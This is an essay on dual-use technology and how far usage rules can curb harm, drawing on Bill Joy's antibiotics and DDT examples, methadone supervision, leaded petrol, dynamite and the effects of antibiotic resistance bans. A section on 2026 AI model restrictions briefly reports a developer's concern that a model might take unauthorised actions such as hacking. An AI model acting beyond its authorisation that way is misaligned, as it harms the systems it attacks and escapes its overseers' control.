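# What antibiotics and pesticides can and cannot teach about dual-use AI

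## Bill Joy's examples and the question they raise

Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* appeared in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules) could lead to human extinction, and that people should give up some of the research behind them. The Register, in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), called the essay a landmark. Early in the essay, Joy used two older inventions, antibiotics and the insecticide DDT, as warnings.

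Joy wrote that overuse of antibiotics had produced perhaps the biggest problem of its kind so far, "the emergence of antibiotic-resistant and much more dangerous bacteria". An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, while any resistant ones survive and multiply. Joy added two cases from the fight against malaria, which mosquitoes spread. Attempts to eliminate the mosquitoes with DDT had left mosquitoes that DDT no longer killed, and the malaria parasite had become resistant to several drugs. The passage is two sentences long, with a note citing *The Coming Plague*, Laurie Garrett's 1994 book on new infectious diseases.

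Joy was making a point about machines. He had just quoted at length from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who, as the "Unabomber", killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and although he called Kaczynski's actions murderous, he saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski imagined a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions, because their decisions bring better results, until people depend on the machines so heavily that they cannot switch them off. Nobody plans this outcome. Joy classed it as an unintended consequence and cited antibiotic-resistant bacteria as evidence that such consequences are real. An antibiotic prescription may help the patient, or at least do him no harm, but it also adds a little to resistance, which nobody intended.

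Joy attributed such surprises to complexity. The parts of a complex system interact and feed back on one another, so a change to one cascades through the rest in ways that are hard to predict, especially when human behaviour is involved. His explanation was general, but a hospital ward illustrates it. A drug changes which bacteria survive there. When doctors see the drug fail, they switch to a different one, which changes the surviving bacteria again.

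Joy returned to antibiotics much later in the essay, when he described his grandmother. She was a nurse for almost 70 years, starting before the First World War, and she believed that taking antibiotics was bad for you unless you absolutely needed them. Joy added that she was not against progress, and that his grandfather, a diabetic, had benefited greatly from treatments that arrived during his lifetime. As Joy remembered it, her rule concerned the patient's own health, not the spread of resistance to other people, though doctors who worry about resistance give much the same advice. Joy took from it a lesson in humility. He wrote that this kind of common sense is often right before the scientific evidence arrives, and he guessed that she would have thought it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" while people still had so much trouble making simple things work.

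### From overuse to knowledge-enabled destruction

Between those two passages, Joy turns to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which, he wrote, "pose a different threat than the technologies that have come before" because their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecular machine that copies itself can become many, and nobody may be able to stop it. Joy had done much of his work on computer networks, where messages can also multiply out of control. He thought the worst result there was a disabled machine or network, whereas copying in the physical world could do far more damage. He quoted the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's description of artificial "bacteria" that outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Specialists nicknamed this outcome "gray goo", and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident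 could cause it. He also recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes insane after his family is murdered and releases a contagious disease he has made.

Joy also compared the new technologies with twentieth-century weapons. Building a nuclear weapon required, at least for a time, raw materials that were practically unobtainable and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Governments did most of this work in their own laboratories, for military ends. Joy expected all these obstacles to disappear. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and nobody would need large facilities or rare materials to use them: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." Anyone can copy ideas, unlike uranium or plutonium. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and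 thought individuals and small groups could cause it, by accident as well as by intent.

He considered and rejected two ways of living with that danger, building defensive shields against each technology and settling space. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was encouraged by the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. Critics such as Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, regard the essay as the kind of dystopian picture that holds back useful research.

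Joy's examples do not quite fit that remedy. Antibiotics and DDT were good tools, and the harm he described came from people using them too often, too widely and with too little restraint. That harm was unintended and built up over many doses and sprayings. His grandmother's rule suits this kind of harm because it keeps the drug available but limits when people take it. Joy never suggested that scientists should not have discovered penicillin. With robotics, genetics and nanotechnology, though, he wanted people to refrain from making some of the tools at all, because he feared the harm that one person or one accident could cause.

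Joy's examples and his forecasts both involve replication, which makes the gap between them easy to miss. The resistant bacteria and mosquitoes in his examples multiply, but they are the targets of the technology and were multiplying long before anyone invented it. In his forecasts, the technology itself multiplies. Joy connects the two halves of his essay with a general claim that people cannot foresee what will happen when they change a complex system. He did not ask whether experience with overused drugs and insecticides can guide anyone who faces a technology that is dangerous in a single use.

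### Six terms

*Dual-use* has long meant that a technology has both civilian and military applications. Joy relied on that distinction when he observed that nuclear work had separated reasonably well into commercial and military parts and that the new fields would not. In a wider sense, a technology is dual-use if its beneficial and harmful uses draw on the same knowledge or tools. Lock-picking is an everyday example, because a locksmith letting a tenant back into her flat needs the same skill and picks as a burglar breaking in.

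A technology's *deployment pattern* is who uses it, how much, where, for what and under which rules. For the cars in a town, that includes the driving age, the amount of traffic, the speed limit outside the school and the bus-only streets. The council can change much of this without changing the cars themselves. *Capability* is what a system, or a person using it, can do. A ladder enables a person to reach an upstairs window, and it still has this capability when it is stored in a shed.

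*Overuse* is use that is harmless or helpful in each case but harmful in total. For example, a reservoir runs low when every household in a district waters its lawn during a drought, though no household does much harm on its own or intends any. *Misuse* is deliberate use to cause harm, as when someone uses the telephone to cheat a pensioner out of his savings, which may take only one call.

*Relinquishment* is a decision not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it. Parents of small children relinquish a swimming pool if they decide not to build one, whereas building a pool and putting a locked fence around it is a way of managing its use.

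### AI models that their developers hold back

During 2026 several AI developers restricted models, or parts of them, because of what the models can do. On 7 April Anthropic published an account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic had concluded the model's cybersecurity abilities were too advanced for a broad release to be responsible. The company instead gave access to selected partners, to give defenders a head start before less careful developers had equally capable models. The participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). In October Anthropic announced three tiers of access to advanced cyber capabilities, which security teams can apply for.

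Google has made similar choices. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) limited a pilot of its 3.5 Flash Cyber model to governments and trusted partners, citing the "dual-use nature" of the technology. Engineers can use a program that finds software flaws to repair them, but attackers can use it to exploit them, much as locksmiths and burglars can use the same picks. At the end of September, Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

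OpenAI has written the principle into its definition of "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when a person supplies only the general goal. The definition does not depend on how many people use the model or what they want it for. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from levels of capability. In September OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features.

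These companies reasoned from capability, as Joy did, but most of their measures are closer to his grandmother's rule. The model exists, and the developer decides who may use it and for what. The developer can enforce that decision only while it controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, for anyone to download and copy. They cannot recall those copies, just as Joy thought people could not put ideas back in a box. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes one response, a framework that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December to restrict when it will release the weights of future models.

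Other measures and proposals concern development itself. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the release of a new model by six weeks and limited its own employees' use of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used a phrase of Joy's as a heading in *The Adolescence of Technology* that January. His reasons for the delay were that, without matching safeguards, bad actors were more likely to misuse the model and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei also favoured legislation that would let a federal body decide when developers must pause. Some insiders want new training to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios.

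Halting training is much closer to relinquishment than keeping a list of approved users. Doctors and farmers have decades of experience with limits on use. How far that experience applies to an AI model depends on whether the danger comes from how people use it or from what it can do even if used only once.

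## Telling harm from use apart from danger in the technology

Many people would say that the danger always comes from use, because technology itself is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this view the neutrality thesis. The linguist Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. If the thesis were true without exception, governments would only need to regulate conduct, and Joy's proposal to give up certain technologies would be a mistake.

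### The neutrality debate

Few philosophers defend in print the thesis that technology is value-neutral. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. Pitt endorses the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* reconstructs his argument as the claim that if an object contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them by examining it, and that they cannot. Pitt imagines studying the plans for a road bridge, where the height of the arch is one number among many and nothing marks it as a moral choice. He adds that a university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a step towards a professional career to its players, and asks whose values it would contain.

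Pitt chose a bridge because of a famous example from Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* Robert Moses, who planned roads and parks around New York from the 1920s, built some two hundred bridges over the Long Island parkways, many of them too low for buses to pass under. According to Winner, Moses did this to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from places such as Jones Beach. Historians dispute the story. Heyndels replies that the dispute hardly matters, because the neutrality thesis is about every possible artefact, so a single possible counterexample defeats it. Miller gives a less contested example, a city bench with high bars between the seats that stop homeless people from lying down. Miller concludes that the bench embodies a value if the bars have no other reasonable justification.

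Benches and bridges show only that some objects are not neutral, and a critic of the thesis can accept that many others are. We can learn more about harm from Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester, because nobody intended any. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Driving the harvester carefully would not have prevented this, because its size and price made large-scale farming easier and small-scale farming harder.

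Guns similarly make violence easier. An essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, argues that guns do not kill by themselves but make it much more likely that people will die in a particular way. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further and holds that a gun turns the person carrying it into a potential gunman. Miller is wary of resting the case on how a gun feels. He carried a rifle for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick, whereas Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered feeling like a superhero. The argument that guns make killing easier does not depend on either man's feelings, because shooting someone from across a street takes less effort and less nerve than stabbing them with a kitchen knife.

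Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* quotes the historian Melvin Kranzberg, who said that technology is "neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral". For anyone deciding what to do about a technology, whether it contains values matters less than how much of its harm would disappear if people used it differently. Winner separates a society's decision about whether to adopt a technology at all from its later decision about how to design and arrange it. He thought people had by far the most freedom when they first introduced a technology, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix the early choices.

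### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

People who study floods and earthquakes divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. It defines exposure as the presence of people and property where the hazard can reach them, and vulnerability as whatever makes them more susceptible to it. A river that floods is a hazard. The houses on its flood plain are exposed, and a bungalow is more vulnerable than a house with an upper floor. A council can reduce the risk without altering the river by moving the houses.

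Rules on use often work in the same way. A factory that uses a toxic solvent can fit extractor fans, which reduce the workers' exposure without changing the hazard. Reducing exposure works less well against someone who wants to do harm, because a poisoner can carry the solvent to his victims. PreventionWeb also distinguishes extensive risk, which comes from frequent events of low severity, from intensive risk, which comes from rarer and more severe ones. Overuse usually produces extensive risk, while a single act of misuse may produce either kind, depending on what the technology can do.

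An accident is unintended harm from a technology that behaves in a way nobody wanted. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accept the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse but argue that it leaves out what they call structural risks. They cite the theory that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much this mattered, but on that account the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. In many structural risks, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. The same is true of overuse, since one household that stops watering its lawn does not save the reservoir. A deliberate poisoning is different because the would-be poisoner can prevent it by changing his mind.

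A single event can fall into more than one of the categories. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The crash was an accident, but the company could have prevented it by leaving the emergency brake on, without changing the technology.

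### A working test

The test that follows is a rough tool for this comparison, and none of the philosophers or risk analysts above proposed it. Let H be the actual harm from a technology over some period. Let B be the harm over the same period under the best enforceable deployment pattern that keeps most of the benefit. Then

deployment share = (H − B) / H

The share ranges from 0, where better rules would remove none of the harm, to 1, where they would remove all of it. *Deployment harm* would mostly disappear under a different and enforceable way of using the same technology, so its share is well above one half. A *capability hazard* is danger that exists as soon as someone willing to cause harm, or the system itself, is able to cause it even once.

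Suppose a town's electric hire scooters cause 40 serious injuries a year. The hire company then remotely caps their speed near schools and in crowded streets. Injuries fall to 10, and nearly all the trips continue. The deployment share is (40 − 10) / 40, or 0.75. A ban would bring injuries to zero, but it does not count toward the share because it would also end the trips.

In the next town, residents own the same model of scooter. They can remove the speed cap at home, and the police catch only a few of them. The same rule cuts injuries from 40 to 32, so the share prevented is 0.2. The scooters are identical, and the share differs because one town can supervise its riders. *On Guns and other Devices* makes the related point that a society where guns circulate freely is different from one that controls them strictly.

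The share is a proportion, so it doesn't measure the amount of harm. A share of 0.9 leaves one death if the total is ten, and 100,000 if the total is a million. Anyone using the test has to look at B as well.

### Methadone

The best figures for a real case come from methadone, an opioid that British doctors prescribe mainly to people dependent on heroin. Treatment greatly reduces deaths among them, but an overdose can kill. *Safe storage of methadone in the home* describes how, before England introduced national guidelines in 1999, patients could collect up to 14 days' supply on one prescription and store it at home. Under the guidelines, patients normally took each dose in front of a pharmacist for at least the first three months. Most pharmacies closed on Sundays, so patients still took Sunday's dose home.

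Strang, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of supervision of methadone consumption on deaths related to methadone overdose*, counted deaths per million daily doses prescribed between 1993 and 2008. Between the first four years and the last four, deaths involving methadone alone fell from 27.1 to 5.8 per million doses in England and from 19.3 to 3.0 in Scotland. Taking the first figure as H and the last as B gives a deployment share of 0.79 in England and 0.84 in Scotland. The share is about three quarters in both countries if every death in which methadone played a part is counted. Prescribing rose sevenfold in England and eighteenfold in Scotland, so patients did not lose the benefit.

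These shares hold only if supervision caused the fall, which a before-and-after comparison cannot prove. The timing supports that explanation, since Scotland introduced supervision widely between 1995 and 2000 and England between 1999 and 2005, and each country's death rate fell at about the time the practice spread. Strang and colleagues also ruled out a decline in heroin use as the cause, because heroin use was rising. Daily dispensing of methadone also became somewhat more common, which may explain part of the improvement. Straight Statistics' *How better methadone prescribing has saved more than 2,500 lives* estimates that better prescribing prevented over 2,600 methadone-only deaths in the two countries between 2001 and 2008.

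Prescription opioids should not all get a score of 0.8. The score is probably lower for tablets taken at home, even where the chemistry is much the same. A patient with long-term pain may take them several times a day for months, and no pharmacist can watch every dose. The doctor can prescribe fewer at a time, but the patient then decides whether to take, save or sell them.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", or igniting the fuel too early. According to *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024), an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, cars then spread lead through the air for about five decades. The lead damaged adults' kidneys, raised their blood pressure and impaired the development of children's brains. In the risk analysts' terms, the lead was the hazard, people in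 dense cities were the most exposed and children the most vulnerable.

The deployment share for leaded petrol is low because B is close to H, even though the harm looks like overuse, since each trip added very little lead. Drivers caused the harm by using the petrol as General Motors intended, and no speed limit or driving lesson would have kept the lead out of the exhaust. A government could have kept leaded petrol out of cities, but most of the cars were there, so most of the benefit would have been lost too.

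Harm can be avoidable even when the share is low. Midgley had already shown that ethanol also prevented knocking. According to Changing Lanes, General Motors passed over ethanol because it could not patent it and so had no way to profit from it. If the technology is defined as "additives that prevent knocking", switching from lead to ethanol changes how people use it, and the share is high. If the technology is defined as leaded petrol, the switch amounts to giving it up, and the share is low. Anyone can therefore shift the share by describing the technology more broadly or narrowly.

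The Bocconi University essay lists leaded petrol among inventions with unexpected effects, but the industry had been warned about it. Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial poisons at Harvard Medical School, said in 1925 that it was a danger to public health, and the industry dismissed her warning. The essay is more useful on remedies. Lead pollution is mostly local, so a single country can deal with its own, whereas repairing damage to the ozone layer requires many countries to act together.

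### Dynamite and nuclear explosives

Alfred Nobel wanted a safer explosive than nitroglycerin, which went off without warning. An explosion of it killed his brother Emil in 1864. Nobel stabilised nitroglycerin by mixing it with a powder of fossilised algae, and he patented the result as dynamite in 1867. This made accidents less likely, but it also gave assassins a bomb they could carry. Changing Lanes links dynamite to a wave of political murders that lasted from the 1870s to the First World War. Prussian troops used dynamite against French fortifications as early as 1870.

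For dynamite, the share depends on the kind of harm. A mine owner can train his workers and lock the store, so the share for accidents is probably high. Licences and records make theft harder, but a thief needs to succeed only once to have a bomb, so the share for terrorism is lower. For war it is close to zero, because the government that would enforce the rule wants the explosive itself. Licensing can also delay production. The French government required licences to make explosives, and the negotiations were still unfinished when the Prussians attacked.

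Nuclear explosives expose a weakness in the test. Armies have used them in war only in 1945, and an enforced rule against their use would have prevented the deaths from those attacks. Measured on past harm, the share is therefore 1, which would put nuclear weapons among the easiest technologies to manage. This is misleading because most of the danger lies in wars that have not happened. For rare disasters, H has to be expected harm, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its damage. Nobody knows those probabilities well.

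Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter attack, and deterrence depends on the ability to destroy cities. No one can remove that ability and keep the benefit, but governments can guard the weapons. Winner called the atom bomb an "inherently political artifact" because its lethal properties require a centralised and rigid chain of command under any kind of regime. Such a chain protects well against theft or a rogue officer, but it offers little protection against a head of government who orders an attack, since its purpose is to carry out that order.

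Enforcement is less effective against dangers in which a single success does all the damage. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to cause a disaster, each with a 1 in 100 chance of success, and that the authorities stop 900 of them. If each success does separate damage, the expected number of disasters falls from ten to one, and the deployment share is 0.9. Now suppose that the first success does all the damage, as with the self-copying organisms that Joy feared. The chance of at least one success among n attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At least one success is almost certain with 1,000 attempts, and the chance is still about 63 per cent with 100, so the deployment share is only 0.37. Nuclear weapons fall between the two cases, because one bomb could destroy a single city or start a war.

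### Perfect users and enforceable rules

One objection to the test is that perfect users would cause almost no harm with most technologies. Perfect quarrymen would never drop a detonator, and perfect governments would never go to war. If B were the harm that perfect users cause, it would be zero for almost everything, so nearly every share would be 1 and the test would only restate the neutrality thesis in algebra. Leaded petrol would be one of the few exceptions, because it poisons people however well drivers behave.

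The word "enforceable" is there to prevent this. B may include only behaviour that some authority can bring about among people who are sometimes careless, greedy or cruel. Having a pharmacist watch patients swallow their methadone counts, while just telling them not to sell it would not count for much. This restriction is enough to stop the shares from all coming out at 1.

It still leaves a good deal to judgement. A government with enough police can enforce almost anything. Winner discussed proposals to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, which would have made it more likely that terrorists could steal some. He expected that the need to prevent theft would create pressure for background checks, wiretapping, informers and possibly martial law, applied to ordinary citizens as well as workers in the industry. Such measures might lower B if B counted only deaths, but they are harms too and belong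 in the sum. People disagree about how much liberty to give up for a given reduction in risk, and the formula cannot settle that.

Sellers also have an incentive to be optimistic about enforcement. Heyndels observes that developers can use the claim of neutrality to evade responsibility for what their products do, and a promise that customers will obey the rules can serve the same purpose. A sensible precaution is to count only rules that someone has already maintained in similar conditions. This puts new technologies at a disadvantage, because they have no such record, and it can make a workable rule look impossible. For example, a national survey of pharmacists in 1995 found no supervised methadone consumption in England, although two general practices in Glasgow had been doing it since 1992.

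## Antibiotics and the spread of resistance

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned the public about resistance in 1945, soon after factories began to mass-produce the drug. Doctors, farmers and governments have since had eight decades to limit the use of antibiotics, and scientists in several countries have measured the effects of such limits. The results differ a good deal between drugs, mainly because of how resistance spreads.

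### How bacteria become resistant

Joy's examples result from what biologists call selection for resistance, which works in much the same way in bacteria and insects. Among many millions of bacteria, a few usually have a trait that happens to protect them from a particular drug. When a patient takes that drug, most of the susceptible bacteria die and the resistant few survive. The survivors then have less competition for food and space, and they pass on their resistance when they divide.

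Fleming (1945), in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, described how bacteria can flourish when a drug suppresses their competitors. He grew two species together on a paper disc near the mould that makes penicillin. Far from the mould, staphylococcus completely stopped the other species from growing. Close to it, penicillin held the staphylococcus back, and the second species, which penicillin did not affect, grew luxuriantly. Fleming also used this effect to isolate bacteria such as the one that causes whooping cough, adding penicillin to the dish to suppress the species that crowded them out. Bacteria compete in a patient's body too, under less controlled conditions.

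Bacteria can also acquire resistance from one another, even across species, because some resistance genes sit on pieces of DNA that move between cells. A gene that spreads among harmless bacteria can therefore turn up later in dangerous ones. For example, the gut bacterium *E. coli* can become resistant to sulphonamides, synthetic drugs that doctors have used since 1935, through mutation. But according to *Resistance evolution under potentiated sulphonamide pressure in Escherichia coli*, it more often picks up an existing resistance gene.

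Antibiotics select for resistance even when people use them correctly, though misuse, such as taking them for a cold, makes it worse. An antibiotic taken for a bladder infection also reaches the rest of the body, so it selects for resistance in bacteria that were causing no harm. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) describes a study of 60 volunteers who took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for five days. The researchers found 61 cases in which gut bacteria with a mutation in a particular gene displaced their susceptible relatives, and in most participants the change had not reversed after 70 days.

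Public health campaigns have the same side effect. Health workers give the antibiotic azithromycin to whole communities to control trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. *An Overview of Macrolide Resistance in Streptococci* reports that these campaigns increased the number of people carrying resistant pneumococci, bacteria that can cause pneumonia but do not cause trachoma. Better prescribing can slow the spread of resistance, but even serious uses like this one select for it, so doctors could stop selecting for it entirely only by giving up antibiotics.

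### A model of the speed

A short calculation shows how much the speed matters. Let p be the share of bacteria that are resistant, so that p/(1 − p) is the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria. If the resistant ones multiply slightly faster each month while people are using the drug, this ratio grows by a constant factor, and its logarithm rises by a constant amount s:

ln(p/(1 − p)) after t months = ln(p/(1 − p)) at the start + s × t

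Suppose s is 0.1, so the ratio grows by about 10.5 per cent a month, and one bacterium in 10,000 is resistant at the start. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real drug.

| Resistant share | Months if s = 0.1 | Months if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 46 | 92 |
| 50% | 92 | 184 |
| 99% | 138 | 276 |

Half the bacteria are resistant after about 92 months, or nearly eight years. The resistant share stays below 1 per cent for the first half of that time, and a hospital that tests a few dozen samples a year could easily miss it. Over the next 46 months, the share rises from 1 to 50 per cent. Halving s doubles these times, so doctors have nearly eight more years in which the drug works at least half the time.

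Now suppose people stop using the drug. Resistance often slows growth, since a bacterium may be using energy on a defence it does not need. If resistance lowers the growth rate by 0.01 a month, the logarithm falls by that amount each month, and the resistant share takes about 460 months, or 38 years, to drop from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. In this example, resistance takes five times as long to decline as it took to spread.

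Resistance carries the same disadvantage while people are still using the drug, so s is the advantage that the drug gives resistant bacteria minus that disadvantage. If the advantage is 0.11 and the disadvantage 0.01, halving use lowers s from 0.1 to 0.045, a fall of slightly more than half. If the disadvantage were larger, halving use could make s negative, and resistance would fall even though doctors still prescribed the drug. With no disadvantage, resistance would stay where it was even if every doctor stopped prescribing. The model leaves out bacteria that arrive from neighbouring hospitals and countries, among other things, but it is enough to make sense of the very different results below.

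### Why patients and farmers use too much

Fleming's lecture includes a hypothetical case in which one person's misuse of penicillin harms another. Mr X has a sore throat, buys some penicillin and takes too little of it, so the streptococci in his throat survive and become resistant. He infects his wife, who develops pneumonia and dies when penicillin fails. Fleming held Mr X's negligence responsible for her death, though Mr X had only wanted to cure his throat and may have recovered.

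In practice, the cost of resistance is usually spread over strangers. Suppose that a course of antibiotics is worth £5 to a patient with a sore throat, because it has a small chance of helping, and that the resistance it adds costs £20, shared among 50 million people. The patient bears far less than a penny of that cost, so taking the drug is sensible. If all 50 million people do the same once a year, each of them gains £5 and loses £20 a year. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality. Telling patients about it is unlikely to change much, because each of them would still be better off taking the drug.

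Doctors add to the problem when they prescribe antibiotics without knowing what is wrong. If they withhold an antibiotic from someone with a serious bacterial infection, the patient may die, whereas a needless prescription rarely has visible consequences. A laboratory test could show whether an antibiotic is needed, but only 36 per cent of countries have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the relevant bacteria and fungi, according to the World Health Organization's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026).

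Farmers are in a similar position. They found by accident that animals grew faster on feed contaminated with the microbes that produce tetracycline, an antibiotic. Low doses of antibiotics then became common in feed for healthy chickens, pigs and cattle. *Regulation of Antibiotic Use in Livestock* notes that farmers could give these "growth promoters" without a vet's prescription. A farmer who stopped using them while others continued would have had slower-growing animals and just as much resistance in the district.

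### The warnings of 1945 and 1969

Fleming thought that anyone might one day be able to buy penicillin in a shop. He feared that ignorant customers would take too little, since bacteria in the laboratory easily became resistant when exposed to doses too weak to kill them. He did not worry about overdoses because penicillin was practically non-poisonous. His advice was "If you use penicillin, use enough", whereas Joy's grandmother objected to the overuse of antibiotics.

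Fleming foresaw resistance decades before it became a crisis, but his advice dealt with only part of the cause. It was right for some diseases, such as tuberculosis, in which patients need several drugs for months and interrupted treatment breeds resistance. In the early 1990s nearly 20 per cent of New York City's tuberculosis cases were resistant to multiple drugs. The city increased its budget for tuberculosis control, had health workers watch more than 1,200 patients take their medicine, and improved infection control in hospitals and in its main jail. As Pennings recounts, the number of cases fell, and so did the proportion that were resistant. But for bacteria that live harmlessly in the gut, every extra course of antibiotics adds to the selection for resistance, however carefully the patient follows the instructions.

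The next famous warning came from Britain. After a *Salmonella* epidemic in the mid-1960s, in which resistance proved transferable to other bacteria, the government appointed the Swann Committee to look into antibiotics on farms. Its 1969 report recommended limiting growth promoters to drugs with "little or no application as therapeutic agents in man or animals", as *Organic Acids and Potential for Modifying the Avian Gastrointestinal Tract* quotes it. The committee judged penicillin and the tetracyclines, among others, unsuitable.

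Britain announced restrictions the same year, and the European Community limited the use of several medically important drugs in feed in 1970. Yet *Toxic confusion*, a history of antibiotic regulation in West Germany, concludes that the British reforms reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance. *Antimicrobial drug use in food-producing animals and associated human health risks* counts nearly two decades between the report and any concrete action by governments. The two accounts differ over whether the early rules count as action, but both imply that the warning did little to restrain farmers at the time.

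The committee's rule also had a gap because it sorted drugs by who used them. Doctors did not prescribe avoparcin, so farmers could feed it to poultry without breaking the rule. But avoparcin is closely related to vancomycin, an important hospital drug, and bacteria that became resistant to avoparcin were also resistant to vancomycin.

### What the growth-promoter bans achieved

In 1986, Sweden became the first country to ban all antibiotic growth promoters, which were then in practically all Swedish feed for pigs and broiler chickens. According to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*, the Federation of Swedish Farmers had asked for a total ban two years earlier, after a public debate in which people objected to farming that depended on routine medication. The request made sense for farmers because a ban that covers every farm removes the fear that a neighbour will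 keep using the drugs and sell cheaper meat.

The clearest measurements come from Denmark, which banned avoparcin in 1995. Pennings reports that around 75 per cent of samples of *Enterococcus faecium*, a gut bacterium, from Danish chickens were resistant at the time of the ban. The share fell to 40 per cent the next year and 20 per cent the year after, and settled between 0 and 5 per cent a few years later. In the model's terms, the logarithm fell by about 0.125 a month in the first year, more than ten times the fitness cost in the example above.

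Denmark stopped using all growth promoters during the 1990s, and in 2006 an EU regulation banned the use of antibiotics relevant to human health to promote growth. Producers had warned that such bans would hurt farmers and animals. *Nonmedical Uses of Antibiotics* cites a 2002 WHO report suggesting that the Danish ban had only a small effect on pig production and no harmful effect on poultry. China's 2017 ban on colistin in animal feed helped reduce resistance, which fell from nearly 50 per cent of *E. coli* samples from pigs in 2015 to below 5 per cent in 2018, although part of the fall came before the ban.

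Growth promotion therefore has a high deployment share, meaning better rules could remove most of the harm. If the share of resistant samples stands in for harm, the Danish figures give a deployment share of at least (75 − 5) / 75, or 0.93. Resistant bacteria in chickens are only an indirect measure of human illness. Still, the ban covered only one way of using the drugs, so vets could go on treating sick animals, and farmers lost little.

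### Finland and Britain

Restricting prescriptions for people has had more mixed results. Finnish doctors cut their use of macrolides, a class of antibiotics that includes erythromycin, from 2.4 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants in 1991 to 1.4 in 1992, and use stayed low. In a 1997 paper, Seppälä and colleagues tracked resistance in group A streptococci, a common cause of sore throats. Pennings reports that resistance peaked at 19 per cent in 1993 and fell to 8.6 per cent by 1996. The Finns were still using macrolides at more than half the old rate, so if the cut caused the fall, resistant strains must have been at enough of a disadvantage for susceptible ones to gain ground despite that use.

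The cut in macrolide use may not explain the whole fall in resistance. *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* found that resistance in the same species also fell in Italy, where macrolide use hardly changed, and cites a Slovenian study in which resistance rose even though use had fallen. Strains of streptococci also spread and decline for reasons unrelated to antibiotic use, so if a resistant strain happened to be declining already, any policy would have appeared to work.

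In Britain, sulphonamide prescriptions fell by 98 per cent during the 1990s, from around 3 million in 1991 to 77,000 in 1999. But Enne and colleagues reported in 2001 that resistance in *E. coli* had not declined, and Pennings notes that it was still high in 2004, which suggests that use alone does not determine resistance.

One possible explanation is that resistance to sulphonamides does not put *E. coli* at a disadvantage. In the model, the resistant share never falls in that case. Another is that vets continued to use the drugs. A third is that resistance to other drugs helps to maintain resistance to sulphonamides. *Genomic Microbial Epidemiology Is Needed to Comprehend the Global Problem* describes how the genes for sulphonamide resistance often sit in the same stretch of DNA as genes for resistance to ampicillin, streptomycin and trimethoprim. When they do, taking ampicillin also selects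 for resistance to sulphonamides.

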